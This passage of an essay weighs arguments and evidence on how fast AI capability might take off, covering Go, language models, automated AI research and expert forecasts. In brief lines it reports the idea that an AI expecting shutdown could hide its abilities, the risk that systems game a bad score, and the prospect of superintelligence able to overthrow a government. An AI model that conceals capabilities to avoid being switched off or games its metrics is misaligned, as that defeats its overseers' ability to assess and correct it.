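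The same models support Yudkowsky's view much less. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero used no human knowledge. No company has pulled as far ahead as DeepMind did in Go. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the same month with identical scores. Progress has also depended heavily on larger models and budgets, which resembles the predictable returns to size that Yudkowsky said would count against his view.

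Much of the progress may have come from better data rather than better designs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a study he paid for, which compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than design did. The main improvements to the data were better ways to filter it and to generate more of it artificially, which AI researchers could develop without being experts in any other subject. These improvements therefore fit poorly with Hanson's picture of many specialists each supplying a part, although the detail could still be in the data instead of the program.

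Language models are good evidence that a broad system can have a simple design, but much weaker evidence that such a system will improve as quickly as AlphaGo Zero.

### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano became the main defender of gradual takeoff with a 2018 essay. His central prediction was that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. World output now doubles in about 25 years, growing 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. Even a gradual takeoff would therefore bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

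His main reason is that people who can build something impressive could usually have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would already have been useful. Large jumps happen mostly in fields where few people were trying, because a well-funded newcomer can make up for years of missing investment at once. When a technology becomes valuable, many teams compete to find every improvement, so each advance tends to be small.

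Yudkowsky replied that a slightly worse version can have almost no effect. He gave the example of a nuclear chain reaction, where each neutron released causes k new ones on average. After n generations, the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of

kⁿ.

Over 10,000 generations, a nuclear reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold if k is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. This small difference in k determines whether a reactor can sustain a reaction. Yudkowsky expects something similar when AI becomes just good enough at improving AI. He also thinks a system that expects people to switch it off could hide its abilities, so the public might not see gradual progress even if it happened.

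His other main example is human evolution. Humans separated from chimpanzees about seven million years ago, and the abilities that evolved for making stone tools and outwitting rivals later turned out to be enough to build nuclear power plants. Complex animals have existed for about 500 million years, so seven million years is about the same share of their history as one year is of the history of AI since 1955. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* rightly calls this comparison very forced.

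Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce an enormous gain in those abilities. AI companies are always looking for useful abilities, so they should find them earlier and in smaller steps. On this view, human evolution is another case of a jump in a neglected area.

The weak point in this answer is that companies try to build products they can sell soon. A deeper kind of intelligence might have little commercial value until it was nearly finished, so companies could neglect it even while spending heavily on AI.

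### Testing both views on Go

In 2021 Christiano estimated how far DeepMind had been ahead of the earlier trend in Go programs. Programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and DeepMind's best program of 2017 was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 3,200 / 200 = 16 years instead of five, so the program was 11 years early. Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware, and thought self-play had exaggerated the gap in ratings. His best guess was about ten years, roughly twice his first estimate, and he acknowledged that the difference was large.

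Christiano thought the first AlphaGo was close to the trend in Go programs' strength. It was four or five stones stronger than the programs of about four years earlier, and programs had been improving by about one stone a year. Yudkowsky suspected that measuring in stones made the jump look smaller in hindsight, and he still considered going from strong amateur to top professional in four years a huge leap. Christiano pointed out that his graph of the trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

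AlphaZero used the same algorithm for chess as for Go. It led Stockfish by about 52 Elo points in their chess match. Chess programs had gained about 42 points a year on average, so this was a little over a year of normal progress, compared with about ten years in Go. Many more people had worked on chess programs than on Go programs, and the best existing chess program was already far better than any human. Draws and the limits of perfect play probably made AlphaZero's lead in chess look smaller, but the difference between the two games still fits Christiano's claim that a new method makes its largest jumps in neglected areas.

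The Go record also gives Yudkowsky's view some support, because even a careful defender of gradual progress first underestimated the jump by half. The record is weak evidence of what happens once a field attracts money, since there is no comparable trend for the best Go programs after 2017. The best evidence on that comes from chess, where decades of work brought mostly steady progress.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that if AI got better at improving AI the way AlphaZero got better at games, takeoff would be extremely fast. But he expected a much more gradual process, in which the time an AI would need to improve itself to far beyond human level halves every year or so. Going from two years to two hours takes 13 halvings, so at that rate an AI that needed two years would come about 13 years before one that needed two hours, and the slower takeoff would happen first. Yudkowsky doubted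 the gap would be that long, because he expected AI to go quickly from being unable to improve itself to improving itself very fast.

### Problems that need data from the world

AlphaZero learned each game by playing against itself, given only the rules, but a program can't find out that way whether a drug is safe or whether a voter will change their mind.

Yudkowsky had expected this objection in 2017. He pointed out that people needed centuries to learn Go even though they had the full rules from the start, so a lack of facts can't be the only thing that makes human learning slow. He argued that people who remain confident that takeoff will be slow must assume that the world contains vital information that even a very fast thinker could not learn quickly. He asked them to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

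The debate resumed in 2025, when the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a small group with a new method might take AI from human level to far beyond it within two years, with few resources and almost no warning. A reader objected that AlphaZero is a poor model for such a jump, because progress in most subjects may depend on how fast a system can collect good data, however much computing power it has. The reader also thought that testing what the system had learned would take a lot of resources from the beginning.

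Byrnes replied that a superintelligent system would only need to be able to find things out quickly, not know everything in advance. He imagined one spending 24 hours reading about cryptocurrency and experimenting with the code, and by the end understanding it better than any human expert. He also imagined a system doing the work of all the world's researchers, with hundreds of thousands of laboratory experiments running at once.

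The first example needs little new data because text and code are already available on computers. The second needs laboratories, and the reader questioned whether a system could acquire them without people noticing. Byrnes's examples show that superhuman learning is possible without breaking any laws of probability, but not that an AI could first reach human level with few resources.

Faster thinking also helps less when part of the work is waiting. If a share p of a project is thinking and AI makes that part s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

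1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a year-long project takes ten months of thinking and two months of waiting for experiments. Thinking a thousand times faster would shorten the project to just over two months, so it would finish only about six times faster. A smarter researcher may need fewer experiments, and some experiments can run at the same time, but an experiment that depends on the result of another has to wait for it.

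Skills vary widely in how much real-world data they require. Swift needed only 50 seconds of real flight to correct its simulator, while Sony's table tennis robot needed matches against increasingly skilled people, and Waymo's cars needed millions of miles to encounter rare events. The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI will master every skill as quickly as it mastered Go, but a weaker reason to doubt fast progress in skills that AI can practise mostly on a computer, which include much of AI research.

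### Can AI research be scored like a game?

In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind about how soon superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and he expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

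The main reason to think general AI will advance as fast is how quickly AI progressed in mathematics. In October 2026, two years after Patel had asked why language models could not combine their enormous knowledge to make discoveries, an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI can prove theorems but has shown very little ability to ask important questions or open new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

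Patel thinks this weakness matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so a long list of proved conjectures may not be worth much to them. AI companies mostly want methods that improve models, even if nobody understands why they work, so a system that tries thousands of ideas and combines results from different fields could be extremely useful to them. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the basic design behind language models, two years earlier. If so, persistence and wide reading might produce even very important advances.

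AI research also has at least one clear score. Researchers train a model on one collection of text, then measure how well it predicts text it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is always 25%, the loss L is 1.39. If it rises to 50%, the loss falls to 0.69. A program can compute this automatically and use it to compare thousands of ideas.

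Cindy Wu, a critic, replied that defining a good score is most of the work. A system trained to improve a bad score will find ways to raise it without becoming more useful, as the boat in CoastRunners did. Patel answered that researchers can check general ability in several ways, such as measuring how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He also suggested training a model only on text from before 1700 and testing whether it could work out general relativity. Using several tests makes cheating harder, but none directly measures whether a system can choose a good research direction.

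### From better AI research to better AI

Patel does not claim that current AI is general. He says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but still can't edit his videos. He thinks AI becomes more general because better learning methods improve many skills at once. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images and computer code. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, then found them useful for many other tasks.

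This part of the argument is stronger than Yudkowsky's inference from Go. A better method for training language models might improve both their medical advice and their programming, whereas being good at Go doesn't make a program good at medicine. It's unclear how much faster progress will become. Patel expects AI to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into a single year. By the formula above, this is possible only if no more than a sixth of the work is something AI can't speed up, such as waiting for training runs to finish.

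AI has already sped up research at some companies. Patel reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic says its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But well-defined tasks are the easiest to automate, so the doubling may overstate how much research as a whole has sped up.

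Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is less encouraging for Patel's view. It found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated, with people still involved, but that AI had not significantly sped up the process as a whole. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article on the report, Google's own index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This pattern would be natural if people had become the slowest part of the process.

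Google's position may already have changed. The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His general assessment is hard to compare with the October report, which looked for a measurable change.

### Will the improvements keep coming faster?

Even fully automated research might not produce a fast takeoff. Christiano described an extreme case in which AI ability doubles every year until AI takes over the research, after which the doublings take six months, then three, and so on. The total time for all later doublings is

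6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months.

If each doubling instead took 20% longer than the last, the first three would take 6, 7.2 and 8.6 months, and progress would keep slowing. The outcome depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the improvements would keep coming faster for long. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil sees around a 20% chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 through such an explosion. His median date for full automation is 2040. He thinks there is too little evidence that AI could keep finding much better ways to use roughly the same computing power and data, which a fast takeoff would require. He still expects rapid gains in narrow skills, including AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam by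 the end of 2027.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50%. He thinks companies will probably automate AI research in 2027, and that AI will then quickly overcome its current weaknesses, including its need for large amounts of data. He and Erdil agree that the possibility is serious enough to require a plan.

Christiano's current estimate is close to these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes it as a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. This doesn't contradict his belief in gradual progress, because gradual progress can still be very fast. But world output has not yet doubled within four years, so if such a system arrived in 2027 and output then doubled in a year, his 2018 prediction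 would be wrong.

### The weakest steps

Each side needs a different step to get from progress in narrow skills to a conclusion about general AI:

| Person | Step the conclusion needs |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | What made progress in Go fast also applies to most problems in the world |
| Hanson | Broad ability needs many complicated, specialised parts |
| Christiano | Companies are already working on the abilities that matter most, so they will find them gradually |
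| Patel | AI that is good at the scorable parts of research can speed up the whole process |
| Erdil | Limited computing power and data will slow the improvements down |

Hanson's inference now looks the weakest, because language models acquired broad ability from a fairly simple design. Yudkowsky's inference is also weak if it rests on Go alone, because few real-world problems allow millions of free, perfectly scored trials.

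Patel avoids much of that difficulty by starting with research that AI can do on a computer. His argument is weakest where it moves from the parts of research that can be scored to research as a whole. In the August 2026 test of open-ended research, AI agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the central questions. Better models may close this gap, and companies may need less human judgement than academic researchers do. But Google's October report suggests that automating parts of the work is not enough alone.

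Christiano's step depends on what companies overlook, which is hard to know in advance. Erdil's step is plausible but mostly untested, because no company has yet let AI run the whole research process with fixed computing power and data.
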